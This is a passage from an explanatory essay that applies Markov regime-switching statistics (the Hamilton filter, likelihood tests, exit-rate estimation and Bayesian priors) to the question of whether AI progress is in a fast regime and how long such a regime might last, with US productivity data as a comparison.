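| Staying probabilities of 0.99, starting probability of 0.01 | 6 | 9 |
| Standard deviation of 3 | 1 | 2 |

The starting probability matters because there are so few readings to outweigh it. Analysts often set it to the long-run share of time the series spends in each regime, which would be 0.5 here. But Hamilton points out that this doesn't work if a shift might be permanent, because the long-run share then gives no information about where the series began. Nobody has seen a clear return to slow growth in AI progress, so the forecaster has to choose the starting probability by judgement.

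A higher staying probability makes a forecaster slower to recognise a shift, because shifts are then rarer and it takes more evidence to accept that one has happened. Someone who thinks regimes last for decades will therefore be late to notice when one ends.

Reducing the noise helps a great deal, but taking readings more often may not help at all. If the noise in each quarter is independent, annualised quarterly growth has a standard deviation of about 8.5 points, compared with 6 for half-yearly growth, so two quarterly readings provide only as much evidence as one half-yearly reading. If part of the noise is measurement error in the scores, quarterly growth rates will be noisier still.

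The example treats the two regimes alike, so the end of a fast regime takes as long to recognise as its start. A delay of 18 months is tolerable if regimes last ten years, but too long for a regime as short as the 18-month spell that some people read into Anthropic's data, because that regime would be over by the time its probability passed 50%.

### Filtered and smoothed probabilities

A filtered probability uses only the data available up to its own date, while a smoothed probability also uses later data. To calculate smoothed probabilities, the analyst works backwards from the end of the series and raises or lowers each filtered probability according to what happened next. In the example, the filtered probability that the first half-year was already fast was 15%. The reading of 16 raised the estimate to 27%, and the reading of 9 lowered it to 20%.

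Charts of past regimes usually show smoothed probabilities, which use data from after each date and so make old shifts look more obvious than they were at the time. The latest date has no later data, so its smoothed and filtered probabilities are the same, and smoothing can't help a forecaster judge whether a fast regime is under way today.

Waiting a little can be a good compromise. From 2005, Hamilton published a recession probability for each quarter only after one further quarter of GDP data had arrived. These probabilities have tracked the NBER's recession dates very well.

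### Estimating the parameters

The example took five parameters as given: two average growth rates, the size of the noise and two staying probabilities. To estimate them by maximum likelihood, an analyst runs the filter with many sets of values and keeps the set with the highest likelihood.

A common shortcut is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It starts with a guess at the parameters and computes smoothed probabilities from them. It then re-estimates each regime's average as a weighted average of growth, using the smoothed probabilities as weights. The new staying probability for the fast regime is a ratio of expected counts:

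p(fast) = expected number of times fast follows fast / expected number of fast periods, leaving out the last period

The algorithm repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing. No round can lower the likelihood, but the process may settle on a local peak and miss a higher one, so analysts try several starting points. Different peaks can describe quite different regimes, as Boldin found for US output.

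One round of EM on the example's three readings (14, 16 and 9) lowers the fast average from 15 to 12.9 and raises the slow average from 8 to 13.0. The two averages are now nearly equal because these readings contain almost no evidence that there are two regimes. The filter could sort the readings into regimes only because its averages came from outside the data.

Real ECI data wouldn't be much better, with only eight half-yearly averages for five parameters. The staying probabilities are the hardest to estimate because they depend on how many shifts the series contains. The economists James Kahn and Robert Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*, ran into this problem with US productivity. They wanted to know what their model would have shown at earlier dates, but a shorter sample might contain no shifts at all. They used parameters from the full sample instead, which gave the model some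 hindsight. (Re-estimating the parameters at each date back to 1997 made little difference.)

### Testing one regime against two

It helps to check that there are two regimes before estimating how long one of them lasts. The textbook method is a likelihood ratio test, in which one fits a one-regime model and a two-regime model, doubles the difference in their log-likelihoods, and compares the result with the chi-squared distribution.

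That table assumes that every parameter has a true value under the simpler model, but the staying probabilities have none if there is only one regime. Every p fits equally well, and, as Hamilton explains, the estimates don't settle on a value as more data arrive. The two-regime model can also use its extra freedom to fit a stretch of data that looks unusual by chance. A large improvement in fit is therefore less surprising than the standard table implies.

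Bell-curve noise also makes regimes harder to tell apart, because two regimes with slightly different averages look almost exactly like one regime with slightly more noise. *Testing the Number of Regimes in Markov Regime Switching Models* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2018) analyses this problem in detail. In the hardest cases, the smallest gap that a test can detect shrinks with only the eighth root of the number of observations, so halving that gap takes 256 times as much data, compared with four times in an ordinary problem.

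Statisticians have found several ways around this. Hansen (1992) derived an upper bound on the distribution of the likelihood ratio when there is only one regime. A test based on this bound limits false positives but can miss real shifts. Carrasco, Hu and Ploberger (2014) devised a test that requires fitting only the one-regime model. If the series has persistent regimes, that model's errors will come in runs, with several high readings and then several low ones. The test checks for such runs over a range of possible persistence and compares the result with simulated data.

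Kasahara and Shimotsu derived the distribution of the likelihood ratio for testing any number of regimes against one more. They also showed that the parametric bootstrap, a simulation method, is valid for this test, and it is probably the most practical option for AI data. The analyst fits the one-regime model and uses it to generate perhaps a thousand artificial series without shifts, then fits both the one-regime and two-regime models to each series. If the likelihood ratio in favour of two regimes is higher for the real data than for 95% of the artificial series, the analyst can reject a single regime at the 5% level.

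Epoch's evidence for a break in ECI calls for similar caution, because an estimated break date is meaningless if no break occurred. Hamilton notes that common criteria for choosing between models, such as Schwarz's, rely on the same assumptions that fail in the likelihood ratio test, so Epoch's odds in favour of two lines are only a rough guide.

Clearly rejecting a one-regime model would not establish that there are two regimes, because smooth acceleration also produces runs of errors. The analyst would still have to rule out smooth curves like those in Epoch's later comparison.

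### US productivity as a real case

The closest real application is to US labour productivity (output per hour). Shifts are rare, the data are noisy, and economists have spent years asking whether a fast regime has begun. Kahn and Rich built their model at the New York Fed and have updated it since. In the version published in the Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (January 2025), trend growth is 1.3% a year in the low regime and 3.0% in the high one. The trend shifted down in 1973, up in 1997 and down again in 2005.

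In the 2003 version, Kahn and Rich estimated a quarterly staying probability of 0.989 for the high-growth regime and 0.984 for the low-growth regime. These imply expected durations of about 23 and 16 years. The standard errors, 0.012 and 0.014, are large enough to make these durations very uncertain. Lowering 0.989 by one standard error cuts the expected duration to 11 years, and raising it by one standard error takes it above 1, the value at which the regime would never end. The estimates came from 55 years of quarterly data that contained only two shifts.

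Productivity growth alone is too noisy to reveal the regime quickly. Mean growth in the two regimes of the 2003 version differed by about 1.5 percentage points, while quarterly growth at an annual rate had a standard deviation of 3.9 points. Under the same calculation as in the ECI example, a year of average readings from the fast regime would multiply the odds of that regime by only 1.3, compared with a factor of 3.9 for ECI.

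Kahn and Rich therefore added two more series, workers' pay per hour and consumer spending per hour worked, both adjusted for inflation. A standard theory of economic growth implies that both should grow at the same long-run rate as productivity. They also included hours of work, with their own trend removed, to help separate the business cycle from the trend in productivity.

With data up to mid-2002, a version of the model with only productivity and hours gave a probability of about 50% that the economy was in the high-growth regime. Adding the extra series raised this to 97%.

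A model of AI progress could similarly combine ECI, time horizons and training compute, but no theory ties these measures to one trend, as Kahn and Rich's theory did for their series. Treating ECI and time horizons as independent evidence would make the model's regime estimates too certain too quickly, because the two may share the same distortion.

### False alarms and late recognition

The productivity model detected the 1997 shift fairly well. With data through the end of 1998, the probability of high growth was 0.69. Adding data for the first quarter of 1999 raised it above 0.9 for the first time. At that time, many economists still argued that the faster growth was a temporary effect of the boom.

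The full model had also given false alarms. In 1977, 1986 and 1992 the real-time probability of high growth reached 0.72, 0.82 and 0.67. With hindsight, Kahn and Rich put those probabilities at 0.10, 0.08 and 0.05. False alarms tended to come during recoveries from recessions, when productivity grows quickly for a while. The smaller model, with only productivity and hours, gave fewer of them, so the extra series led to faster recognition but more mistakes. On balance the extra series seem to have been worth including, although the full model's forecasts of productivity growth were only slightly more accurate.

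The Cleveland Fed article counts the slowdown of 2005 as another shift that the model would have recognised within about two years. That is true of the data available each August, which the article uses, but the updates in between were less consistent. In November 2006, Kahn and Rich reported in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* that the previous year's warning signs had been a "false alarm". Revised pay figures had removed those signs, even though the slowdown had already begun.

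| Data available in | Probability of the low-growth regime |
| --- | --- |
| November 2006 | Below 0.05 |
| August 2007 | High, with the shift dated back to 2004 |
| June 2011 | About 0.4 |
| August 2011 | About 0.9 |

*The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed* (Kahn and Rich, 2011) is the source of the later entries. The probability jumped in the summer of 2007 more because of revisions to the previous three years' data than because of any new quarter's data. Productivity then grew strongly in 2009, and the probability fluctuated until further revisions in August 2011 raised it again. A forecaster who followed the model as it was updated would therefore have been wrong in late 2006, right in 2007, and unsure again by 2011, six years after the shift.

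The Hamilton filter treats each observation as final. Its probabilities account for noise in growth but not for the chance that a statistical agency will later revise the figures. A filter applied to ECI would have the same weakness, because a revised score for a single AI model could shift the estimated date of the break.

### What the productivity models showed in 2025

In January 2025, the Cleveland Fed article put the probability that the US economy had returned to high productivity growth at 41%. Data revisions were again a large part of the reason. Data up to August 2024 had indicated low growth, despite strong productivity figures for 2023. The government then revised productivity growth since late 2019 up by 0.21 percentage points a year, and growth in pay and consumption up by more. The article also warns that the probability rose in the mid-1980s and early 1990s without a lasting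 shift, and that AI was too new to have contributed much to recent growth.

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) applies a similar model, by Andrew Foerster and Christian Matthes, to labour productivity and to total factor productivity, which measures how efficiently the economy uses labour and capital together. For the last quarter of 2025, the estimated probability of the high-growth regime was 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on total factor productivity. Heavy investment in data centres and other AI equipment could explain the gap, since better equipment raises output per hour even if the economy is no more efficient overall.

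The same article repeats the exercise with data that stop in 1997, when the computer and internet boom was already under way. Both probabilities were rising, and the one based on labour productivity was more optimistic, but neither was conclusive. Even this test makes the model look more useful than it would have been at the time, because it uses revised data. According to *The AI Moment?* (Daly, 2026), the figures published in 1995 and 1996 showed no acceleration in productivity. Later revisions showed that productivity had begun to speed up before 1995.

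Alan Greenspan, who then chaired the Federal Reserve, recognised the boom sooner because he distrusted the official figures. According to Daly, he saw that they didn't fit the surge in computer investment, and he looked at detailed data and asked company executives how they were using the computers. AI forecasters can similarly look beyond benchmark scores. When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, they could see that developers had found a new way to train models, long before a filter applied to half-yearly scores could have put the probability of a regime shift at 50%.

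This kind of judgement has a mixed record too. Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (2026) recounts that the Congressional Budget Office more than doubled its ten-year projection of productivity growth between 1997 and 2001. Private forecasters had raised their forecasts to 2.5% a year by 2004, just as the boom was ending, and growth over the following decade was 1.3%. By 2023 they had cut their forecasts to 1.3%, when productivity growth may have been about to pick up again.

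## What one or two observed shifts can reveal about duration

Forecasters have to use the Hamilton filter to infer which regime was in force at each date before they can estimate how long regimes last. Even if they knew for certain when AI progress had been fast, their estimates would still be very imprecise, because so few fast regimes have ended.

### The likelihood of an exit rate

If the exit rate is λ, a spell that ends after t years has a probability density of λe^(−λt). It has to survive for t years, which has probability e^(−λt), and then end. A spell that is still running after t years contributes only the survival part, e^(−λt). Multiplying these terms over all the spells gives the likelihood of the whole history:

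L(λ) = λ^k × e^(−λT)

where k is the number of exits and T is the total number of years spent in the fast regime, including the years of an unfinished spell. The lengths of the individual spells drop out, so completed spells of 18 and 7 years provide the same evidence as two of 12.5 years.

The log-likelihood is k ln λ − λT. Its slope, k/λ − T, is zero at the maximum likelihood estimate, λ = k/T, so the estimated expected duration is T/k. The postwar United States had about 64 years of expansion and 12 exits from it, which gives an estimate of 5.3 years.

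Averaging only the completed spells gives too low an estimate. In the recurring-boom history, the two completed AI booms lasted 12.5 years on average. Adding the 14 years of the unfinished boom brings T to 39 years and the estimate to 19.5 years. Those 14 years count because the regime could have ended in any of them but did not.

### Why precision depends on the number of exits

The standard error of the estimate depends on how sharply the log likelihood curves at its peak. Its second derivative is −k/λ², which equals −T²/k at λ = k/T. The standard error is 1 over the square root of the size of this curvature, or √k/T. Dividing by the estimate itself, k/T, gives the relative standard error:

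relative standard error = 1/√k

With one exit, the standard error is as large as the estimate. It is 71% of the estimate with two exits and 29% with the 12 exits from postwar US expansions. Reducing it to 10% takes 100 exits. The formula does not include T, so a longer record reduces the relative error only if it contains more exits.

This rule assumes the regimes are known, but its results are close to those of full Markov-switching models. In the productivity model that Kahn and Rich published in 2003, each regime had ended once in 55 years, so the rule predicts a relative standard error of 100%. Their estimated chance of leaving the high-growth regime was 0.011 per quarter, with a standard error of 0.012, or 109% of the estimate. The relative standard error for the low-growth regime was 88%.

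The rule also works for Hamilton's recession model. Seven US expansions ended between 1951 and 1984, which implies a relative standard error of 38%. The model's estimate of the average expansion length is 10.4 quarters, and applying that error on a logarithmic scale gives a 95% interval of 5.0 to 21.8 quarters. The Stata manual reports an interval of 5.0 to 23.1 quarters from the full model.

### Why weekly data are no better than yearly data

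The large amount of data available to AI researchers does not make the estimated duration more precise, even though laboratories release new models almost every week and one could record the best score on a benchmark every day.

In discrete time, the likelihood is p^(n−k) × (1 − p)^k, where p is the probability of staying in the fast regime, n is the number of periods that began in it, and k is the number of exits. Hamilton shows that once the regimes are known, the only evidence about the staying probabilities is how often each regime continued and how often it switched to another. For the recurring-boom history, yearly data give 2 exits in 39 periods and an exit probability of 0.051. Weekly data give 2 exits in about 2,035 periods and an exit probability of 0.00098. Both imply an expected duration of 19.5 years and a relative standard error of 71% for the yearly exit rate. The weekly series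 has about 2,000 more observations, but they only show the regime continuing, which the yearly data already showed.

More frequent data can help to date a shift, but the date affects the estimate less than the number of exits does. If the first AI boom ended in 1966 instead of 1974, T falls from 39 to 31 years and the estimate from 19.5 to 15.5 years. Counting only one of the two AI winters as a real exit would more than double the estimate.

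### Two exits in 39 years

Two exits provide only weak evidence about expected duration. In the recurring-boom history, the log likelihood peaks at an expected duration of 19.5 years, and is only 0.56 lower at 10 years and 0.39 lower at 39 years. This means the record of booms and winters is 1.8 times as likely with an expected duration of 19.5 years as with 10 years, and 1.5 times as likely as with 39 years.

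If the true expected duration were exactly 19.5 years, about 14% of histories with 39 years of fast progress would contain no exit, 27% one, 27% two, 18% three and 14% four or more. A forecaster would estimate an infinite duration, 39 years, 19.5 years, 13 years or less than 10 years, depending on how many exits happened by chance.

An approximate 95% interval for the exit rate contains every value whose log likelihood is within 1.92 of the peak. For the recurring-boom history, this gives expected durations from about 6 to 117 years. The standard interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, doesn't work here because it runs from −0.02 to 0.12 per year, and an exit rate can't be negative.

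### What a regime without an exit can rule out

The single-era and recent-speed-up histories contain no exits, so the likelihood is e^(−λT). It is highest at λ = 0, where p = 1 and the expected duration is infinite. The estimate would be the same after 14 years, 2.7 years or a single week.

The data do provide a lower bound. If the exit rate were high, the regime would probably have ended by now. The chance of surviving T years falls to 5% when λT = ln 20, or about 3, so the 95% bound is

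λ ≤ 3/T

For the single-era history, with T = 14, the exit rate is at most about 0.21 per year and the expected duration is at least 4.7 years. For the recent-speed-up history, with T = 2.7, the expected duration is at least 0.9 years. Neither history gives an upper bound on the expected duration.

The table below compares the three histories. Each entry is the likelihood at a given expected duration, divided by the highest likelihood for that history. For a history with no exit, the entry is the probability that the regime would have lasted as long as it has.

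| Expected duration | Single-era | Recurring-boom | Recent-speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 0.001 | Below 0.001 | 0.26 |
| 5 years | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| 10 years | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 20 years | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 50 years | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| 100 years | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.97 |
| Never ends | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The single-era and recurring-boom histories both fit badly with an expected duration of five years or less. Only the recurring-boom history provides evidence against very long durations, and that evidence comes entirely from the two AI winters. The recent-speed-up history rules out almost no expected durations, since even two years has a relative likelihood of 0.26.

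The lower bounds are probably too strong, because people only ask about regimes that have lasted long enough to notice. If the ECI had risen quickly for six months in 2024 and then slowed down, Epoch could hardly have found a break. If a fast regime must last 18 months before anyone recognises it, as in the earlier filter example, then every regime under discussion has survived that long, and its survival through those months provides no evidence about the exit rate. Excluding those months reduces T to 1.2 years for the recent-speed-up history and lowers the bound on the expected duration from 0.9 to 0.4 years. The single-era bound falls only from 4.7 to 4.2 years.

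A single disputed exit can also change the estimate greatly. If Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 ended one fast regime and began another with the same exit rate, the recent-speed-up history has one exit in 2.7 years. The estimated duration then drops from infinity to 2.7 years, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.6 to 47 years.

### Why standard errors fail when the estimate is p = 1

With no exits, the log likelihood is −λT, a straight line with its maximum at λ = 0. This estimate is at the edge of the allowed range because a rate can't be negative. In discrete time, the edge is p = 1. The usual standard error is calculated from the curvature of the log likelihood at its peak, so it can't be calculated for a straight line, which has no curvature.

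Two textbook formulas for the standard error of p normally agree but give different answers here. For 14 yearly observations without an exit, √(p(1 − p)/n) gives 0, which would mean that the regime was certain to last forever. The curvature of the log likelihood as a function of p gives 0.27, and the resulting interval extends far above 1. The 3/T bound avoids both problems because it uses the probability of the observed history directly. It implies that p is at least 0.81 per year.

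The general theory does not cover this case either. Standard errors for Markov-switching models rely on asymptotic results, which describe what happens as a series grows without limit. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2018) prove in *Asymptotic Properties of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator in Regime Switching Econometric Models* that the estimates then follow a bell curve around the true values. Their proof assumes that the true parameters lie strictly inside their allowed range, which rules out estimating a staying probability whose true value is 1. It also assumes that the process can get from any regime to any other within some fixed number of periods. Under this assumption, the series keeps returning to each regime, and the number of exits grows with the number of observations.

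Earlier proofs required that every move between regimes be possible in a single period. *Asymptotic Properties of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator in Regime-Switching Models* (Li and Liu, 2021) explains that these proofs show that the influence of the starting regime fades at a steady rate, and that a transition probability of zero undermines this argument. The requirement excluded even Hamilton's 1989 model, in which growth depends on past regimes as well as the present one, so economists used that model's standard errors for almost thirty years without a proof that they were valid in long series. The newer proofs allow some transition probabilities to be zero but still require some route back to every regime, which a permanent shift does not have.

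### What simulations show about small samples

Even when the assumptions hold, the bell curve may be a poor approximation in a short series. In *Finite-sample properties of the maximum likelihood estimator in autoregressive models*, Psaradakis and Sola (1998) studied models whose average and variance both switch. They found that the usual approximations are often poor for the sample sizes typical of annual and quarterly data.

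Kasahara and Shimotsu measured how often nominal 95% intervals contain the true staying probabilities. They simulated 1,000 series of each length from two models. One was Hamilton's recession model, with staying probabilities of 0.905 and 0.755. The other described the time between changes in a stock price, with both staying probabilities set to 0.95. These probabilities determine how many exits to expect in a series of a given length.

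| Model | Observations | Expected exits from each regime | Intervals containing the true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stock price | 200 | 5 | 71–76% |
| Stock price | 400 | 10 | 83–84% |
| Stock price | 800 | 20 | 89–91% |
| Hamilton | 200 | 14 | 91–92% |
| Hamilton | 400 | 27 | 93–94% |
| Hamilton | 800 | 55 | 94% |

The intervals were roughly right once there were a few dozen exits from each regime, but with only five exits, about a quarter of the intervals missed the true value. The number of exits explains only part of this difference, because the regimes in the stock-price model also overlap more, which makes them harder to tell apart. Still, 200 observations were enough for fairly accurate intervals in one model and far too few in the other. No history of AI progress has more than two exits, well below the smallest number in the table.

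Simulation can sometimes correct the intervals. The analyst uses the bootstrap again, but now re-estimates the parameters on each artificial series and uses the spread of those estimates in place of the bell curve. *Finite-sample properties of the bootstrap estimator in a Markov-switching model* reports that this often gives good approximations in small samples. But it can't help when the history contains no exits. The fitted model then has p = 1, so if the analyst takes the regimes as known, the regime never ends in any artificial series either. Every re-estimate is therefore also p = 1, and the bootstrap interval has zero width.

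### The further loss when the regimes are hidden

In practice nobody knows the regimes for certain, so k and T are uncertain too. The proof by Kasahara and Shimotsu uses the missing information principle, which also shows how much this uncertainty reduces precision. The information in the observed series equals the average information there would be if the regimes were known, minus the variance of the log likelihood's slope across the regime histories that could have produced the data.

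The disputed Anthropic shift makes a simple example. Suppose the data leave a probability q that a fast regime ended in late 2025, while T is 2.7 years either way. The expected number of exits is q and its variance is q(1 − q), so the information left is

q − q(1 − q) = q²

times that from one certain exit. An exit with a probability of 90% is therefore worth about 0.8 of a certain one, but an exit with a probability of 50% is worth only a quarter. The relative standard error in that case is 1/√0.25, or 200%.

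The growth rate in each regime is also unknown, and different estimates can change which periods count as fast, as they did in Boldin's alternative solutions for US output.

### Regimes that return and breaks that last

Everything so far has assumed that a fast regime has some chance of ending. A different kind of model assumes that it has none. In Chib (1998), *Estimation and comparison of multiple change-point models*, the regimes come in a fixed order, and in each period the process can only stay where it is or move to the next regime. Statisticians call this a change-point model. With one shift, the transition probabilities are:

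| Regime this period | Slow next period | Fast next period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | q | 1 − q |
| Fast | 0 | 1 |

The expected duration before the break is 1/(1 − q), where q is the staying probability of the slow regime. This is the same formula as for an ordinary regime (Kim, Morley and Nelson, 2000, *Is There a Structural Break in the Equity Premium?*). The fast regime lasts forever because the modeller has set its staying probability to 1. In an ordinary Markov-switching model, that probability would be estimated.

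After a single shift, the two kinds of model are hard to tell apart from the data. If the slow regime in the single-era history ran from 1956 to 2012, both models fit those years equally well, so they differ only in the probability they give to the next 14 years passing without an exit. The one-way model gives this a probability of 1. A model in which regimes recur, and the fast one has an expected duration of 20 years, gives it a probability of e^(−14/20), or 0.50. The one-way model fits better by a factor of two, which is "very slight" evidence on the scale economists commonly use for such comparisons. If the recurring model's exit rate is a free parameter, its best-fitting value is zero, and the two models fit equally well.

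The recurring and one-way models imply very different futures. In the recurring model, the present fast regime has a 37% chance of lasting another 20 years. If slow regimes last 56 years on average, AI progress is fast about a quarter of the time in the long run. In the one-way model, both the chance of lasting another 20 years and the long-run share of time in the fast regime are 100%. Song and Woźniak note that change-point models in general put all the long-run probability on the last regime.

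More years of fast progress would settle the question very slowly. Evidence counts as "strong" on the same scale when the data are ten times as probable under one model as under the other. If the recurring model has an expected duration of 20 years, the fast period would have to last 46 years, until 2058, to reach that threshold. A clear return to slow growth, however, would refute the one-way model immediately.

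Series with many shifts are more informative. Kim, Morley and Nelson studied monthly US stock returns from 1926 to 1991, when volatility repeatedly rose and fell. They found strong evidence that volatility switches back and forth, and that this switching process changed lastingly around 1941. One model can contain both kinds of change, but the data must include enough shifts to tell them apart.

With a single shift, the modeller has to choose between treating it as a structural break and treating it as a switch between regimes. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes these as "different priors about the shape of change" and says that choosing between them is an economic judgment before it is a statistical one. For AI, one could argue that the shift of 2012 was permanent because nobody will forget how to train neural networks. That is a good reason to expect AI to keep the abilities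 it has gained, but a weaker reason to expect training compute to keep growing fourfold a year, because that growth requires developers to keep spending more.

### The US economy after 1984

Economists faced a similar problem when the US economy became more stable in the 1980s, a change later called the Great Moderation. In *Has The U.S. Economy Become More Stable?*, Kim and Nelson (1999) used a model in which recessions and expansions keep recurring, but the shift to greater stability happens once, at an unknown date. They found that the most likely date was the first quarter of 1984.

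*The Less Volatile U.S. Economy* (Kim, Nelson and Piger, 2000) fitted a one-way model to quarterly output growth from 1953 to 1998. After the break, the variance of the unpredictable part of growth was a fifth of its earlier level. The data were about 70 million times as likely under the model with a break as under one without.

When those data ended, the stable regime was 14 years old, the same age as the deep learning era in December 2026. Even overwhelming evidence of a break did not show that it would last, because the model assumed that it would. The paper lists better monetary policy, structural changes such as improved inventory management, and good luck as possible causes, and notes that these have very different implications for whether the stability could continue. It found that data on different sectors of the economy could not rule out any of them.

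According to *Is the Great Moderation over?*, many economists and policymakers came to see the lower volatility as probably permanent, but the severe recession that began in late 2007 led some to conclude that it had ended. Charles, Darné and Ferrara (2018), in *Does the Great Recession Imply the End of the Great Moderation?*, later tested for breaks in a group of advanced economies. They found that the recession had a large but short-lived effect on growth, and they found no evidence that the stable regime had ended. Those who expected the stability to last may have been right, but the data available in 1998 could not have shown it. A deep slump in AI progress lasting a year or two could similarly be mistaken for the end of the fast regime.

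### Allowing for further breaks

A forecaster can accept that AI will never return to its old slow regime and still expect the present one to give way to a new one, such as a still faster regime or a moderate one. Hamilton observes that it is unclear how to forecast with Chib's model, because it has no regimes beyond the last one in the data. He mentions a proposal by Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann to add future breaks and predict them from the size and duration of past regimes.

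Such a forecast has to use data from regimes that have already ended. The simplest version assumes that every regime has the same exit rate, so the end of a slow regime counts as evidence about the fast one. The compute series has one exit in about 70 years, counting from 1956, which gives an estimated duration of about 70 years. ECI has one exit in the five years since December 2021, which gives five years. Each estimate has a relative standard error of 100%. Without those data from ended regimes, both series give an infinite duration, so the finite estimates depend entirely on the assumption of equal exit rates.

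Requiring a fixed number of breaks within the sample can also favour dates near its end, as Koop and Potter (2004) show in *Prior Elicitation in Multiple Change-Point Models*. Suppose an analyst assumes exactly two breaks, with the earlier one equally likely at any date and the later one equally likely at any date after that. Before the analyst looks at any data, this seemingly neutral assumption gives the later break about a one-third chance of falling in the final tenth of the sample. In five years of ECI scores, the final tenth is the most recent six months, so an analyst using this method to look for a second speed-up in AI progress would be inclined to find a recent one.

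## Choosing a prior and showing how much of the answer it supplies

A record without exits sets a lower bound on the expected duration of a fast regime but no upper bound. Forecasters who want a figure have to add an assumption. In Bayesian statistics, they state it explicitly as a prior, a probability distribution for the exit rate before they use the data. They then multiply the prior by the likelihood to get a posterior, the distribution after they use the data. The prior can supply most of the answer when the record has two exits or none, though its choice would hardly matter with dozens.

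### Updating a Beta prior

For a staying probability p, the usual prior is a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), with density proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). The analyst chooses a and b. The likelihood of k exits in n periods is p^(n−k) × (1 − p)^k, so the product of the two is

p^(a+n−k−1) × (1 − p)^(b+k−1)

The posterior is also a Beta distribution, Beta(a + n − k, b + k). Hamilton shows that updating the prior means adding the n − k times the regime continued to a and the k exits to b. The prior therefore has the same effect as extra data in which the regime continued a times and ended b times.

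The posterior expected duration is the average of 1/(1 − p) over this distribution. Multiplying the density by 1/(1 − p) lowers the exponent of (1 − p) by one, which leaves a Beta density with a different constant. The ratio of the constants gives

expected duration = (a + b + n − 1)/(b + k − 1)

if b + k is above 1. If b + k is 1 or less, the average is infinite. The single-era history has 14 yearly observations and no exit, and with a = 1 it gives these results:

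| b | Posterior expected duration | Chance of ten more fast years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Infinite | 0.60 |
| 2 | 16 years | 0.37 |
| 3 | 8.5 years | 0.23 |

Every row uses the same data, but changing b from 1 to 3 reduces the expected duration from infinity to less than the regime's present age. We cannot determine from the record of AI progress which b is right.

### Where the infinite average comes from

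With b = 1, half of the posterior probability lies below p = 0.955, which implies an expected duration of less than about 22 years. The average duration is infinite because of values of p extremely close to 1. Those between 0.999 and 0.9999 have a posterior probability of only 1.3%, but they imply durations of 1,000 to 10,000 years and so add about 34 years to the average. Values between 0.9999 and 0.99999 are a tenth as likely and imply durations ten times as long, so they add another 34 years. Each further range of this kind adds about the same amount, so the sum grows without limit. Fourteen years of data can't distinguish these values from one another, so their weight comes almost entirely from the prior.

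Simulation can mask this problem. When the regimes are hidden, analysts often use the Gibbs sampler, which Hamilton describes. It draws a complete history of regimes from the current parameter values, counts the continuations and exits in that history, and draws a new p from the updated Beta distribution. It then redraws the growth rates and starts again. Hamilton suggests discarding about the first million draws and keeping the next million. The average of 1/(1 − p) over those draws is always finite, so the software will print an expected duration even when the true average is infinite, and a second run could print a very different one.

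Sims and Zha (2005), in *Were There Regime Switches in U.S. Monetary Policy?*, describe a related problem. Some of the simulated histories may contain no periods in one of the regimes, in which case the sampler draws that regime's parameters from the prior alone.

### The chance of more fast years

It is easier to work with the exit rate λ from here on. The convenient prior is a gamma distribution, with density proportional to λ^(A₀−1) × e^(−B₀λ). The likelihood of k exits in T years is λ^k × e^(−λT), so the posterior is also a gamma distribution, with

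A = A₀ + k and B = B₀ + T

This prior can also be read as imaginary data of A₀ exits in B₀ years. The posterior mean of the expected duration 1/λ is B/(A − 1), which is infinite if A is 1 or less.

For a known λ, the chance that the regime lasts s more years is e^(−λs). Averaging this over the posterior means integrating

e^(−λs) × B^A × λ^(A−1) × e^(−Bλ) / Γ(A)

over all positive λ, where Γ(A) is the gamma function, a constant that makes the density integrate to 1. The powers of e combine into e^(−(B+s)λ), the integral of λ^(A−1) × e^(−(B+s)λ) is Γ(A)/(B + s)^A, and the result is

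P(s more years) = (B/(B + s))^A

This probability is a better headline figure than the expected duration. It always exists, and it barely depends on whether the exit rate is one in a thousand years or one in a million, because either rate makes ten more years almost certain. It is also what people planning for the next decade want to know. Setting it to one half and solving for time gives the median remaining time, B × (2^(1/A) − 1), which is always finite.

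Every further year without an exit raises B and leaves A alone, so the chance of ten more years rises with the regime's age.

### Gott's argument from a thing's age

When A = 1 and B₀ = 0, the chance of at least s more years is T/(T + s). The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula in 1993 without mentioning exit rates. If someone comes across a thing at a random moment in its lifetime, the fraction of the lifetime already over is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The thing lasts at least s more years if that fraction is at most T/(T + s), which has probability T/(T + s).

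Gott had tried the idea on the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old when he visited in 1969. He gave the Wall an even chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later. For a fast AI era that has lasted 14 years so far, the corresponding 50% range is 4.7 to 42 more years. The 95% range is about four months to 546 years.

The main objection is that people ask about a regime because something has recently changed, not at a random moment. Someone who applies the formula as soon as a regime begins will always have a small T and so predict an early end. Gott accepted this and gave the example of a wedding guest, who can't use the marriage's age to predict its length because the guest is there to see it start. He replied that the rule is for cases where the observer's timing is unrelated to when the thing begins or ends. By that standard, the rule is tolerable for the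 era that began in 2012 but poor for the speed-up of 2024, which forecasters were discussing within two years.

The argument also uses a prior, one proportional to 1/λ, which favours no particular time scale and is equivalent to having seen no exits in no years. If the analyst arrives at a random moment, the density of finding the regime at age T is λe^(−λT). Multiplying this by the prior gives e^(−λT), a gamma posterior with A = 1. The assumption of a random arrival therefore adds one imaginary exit. Without it, A would be zero and the formula would give the regime a 100% chance of lasting any number of years.

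### Flat priors and Laplace's rule

A flat prior on λ also has A₀ = 1 and B₀ = 0, so it gives Gott's answer. Although it is flat, it favours regimes that end within weeks, because it gives exit rates between 10 and 11 per year as much weight as those between 0 and 1.

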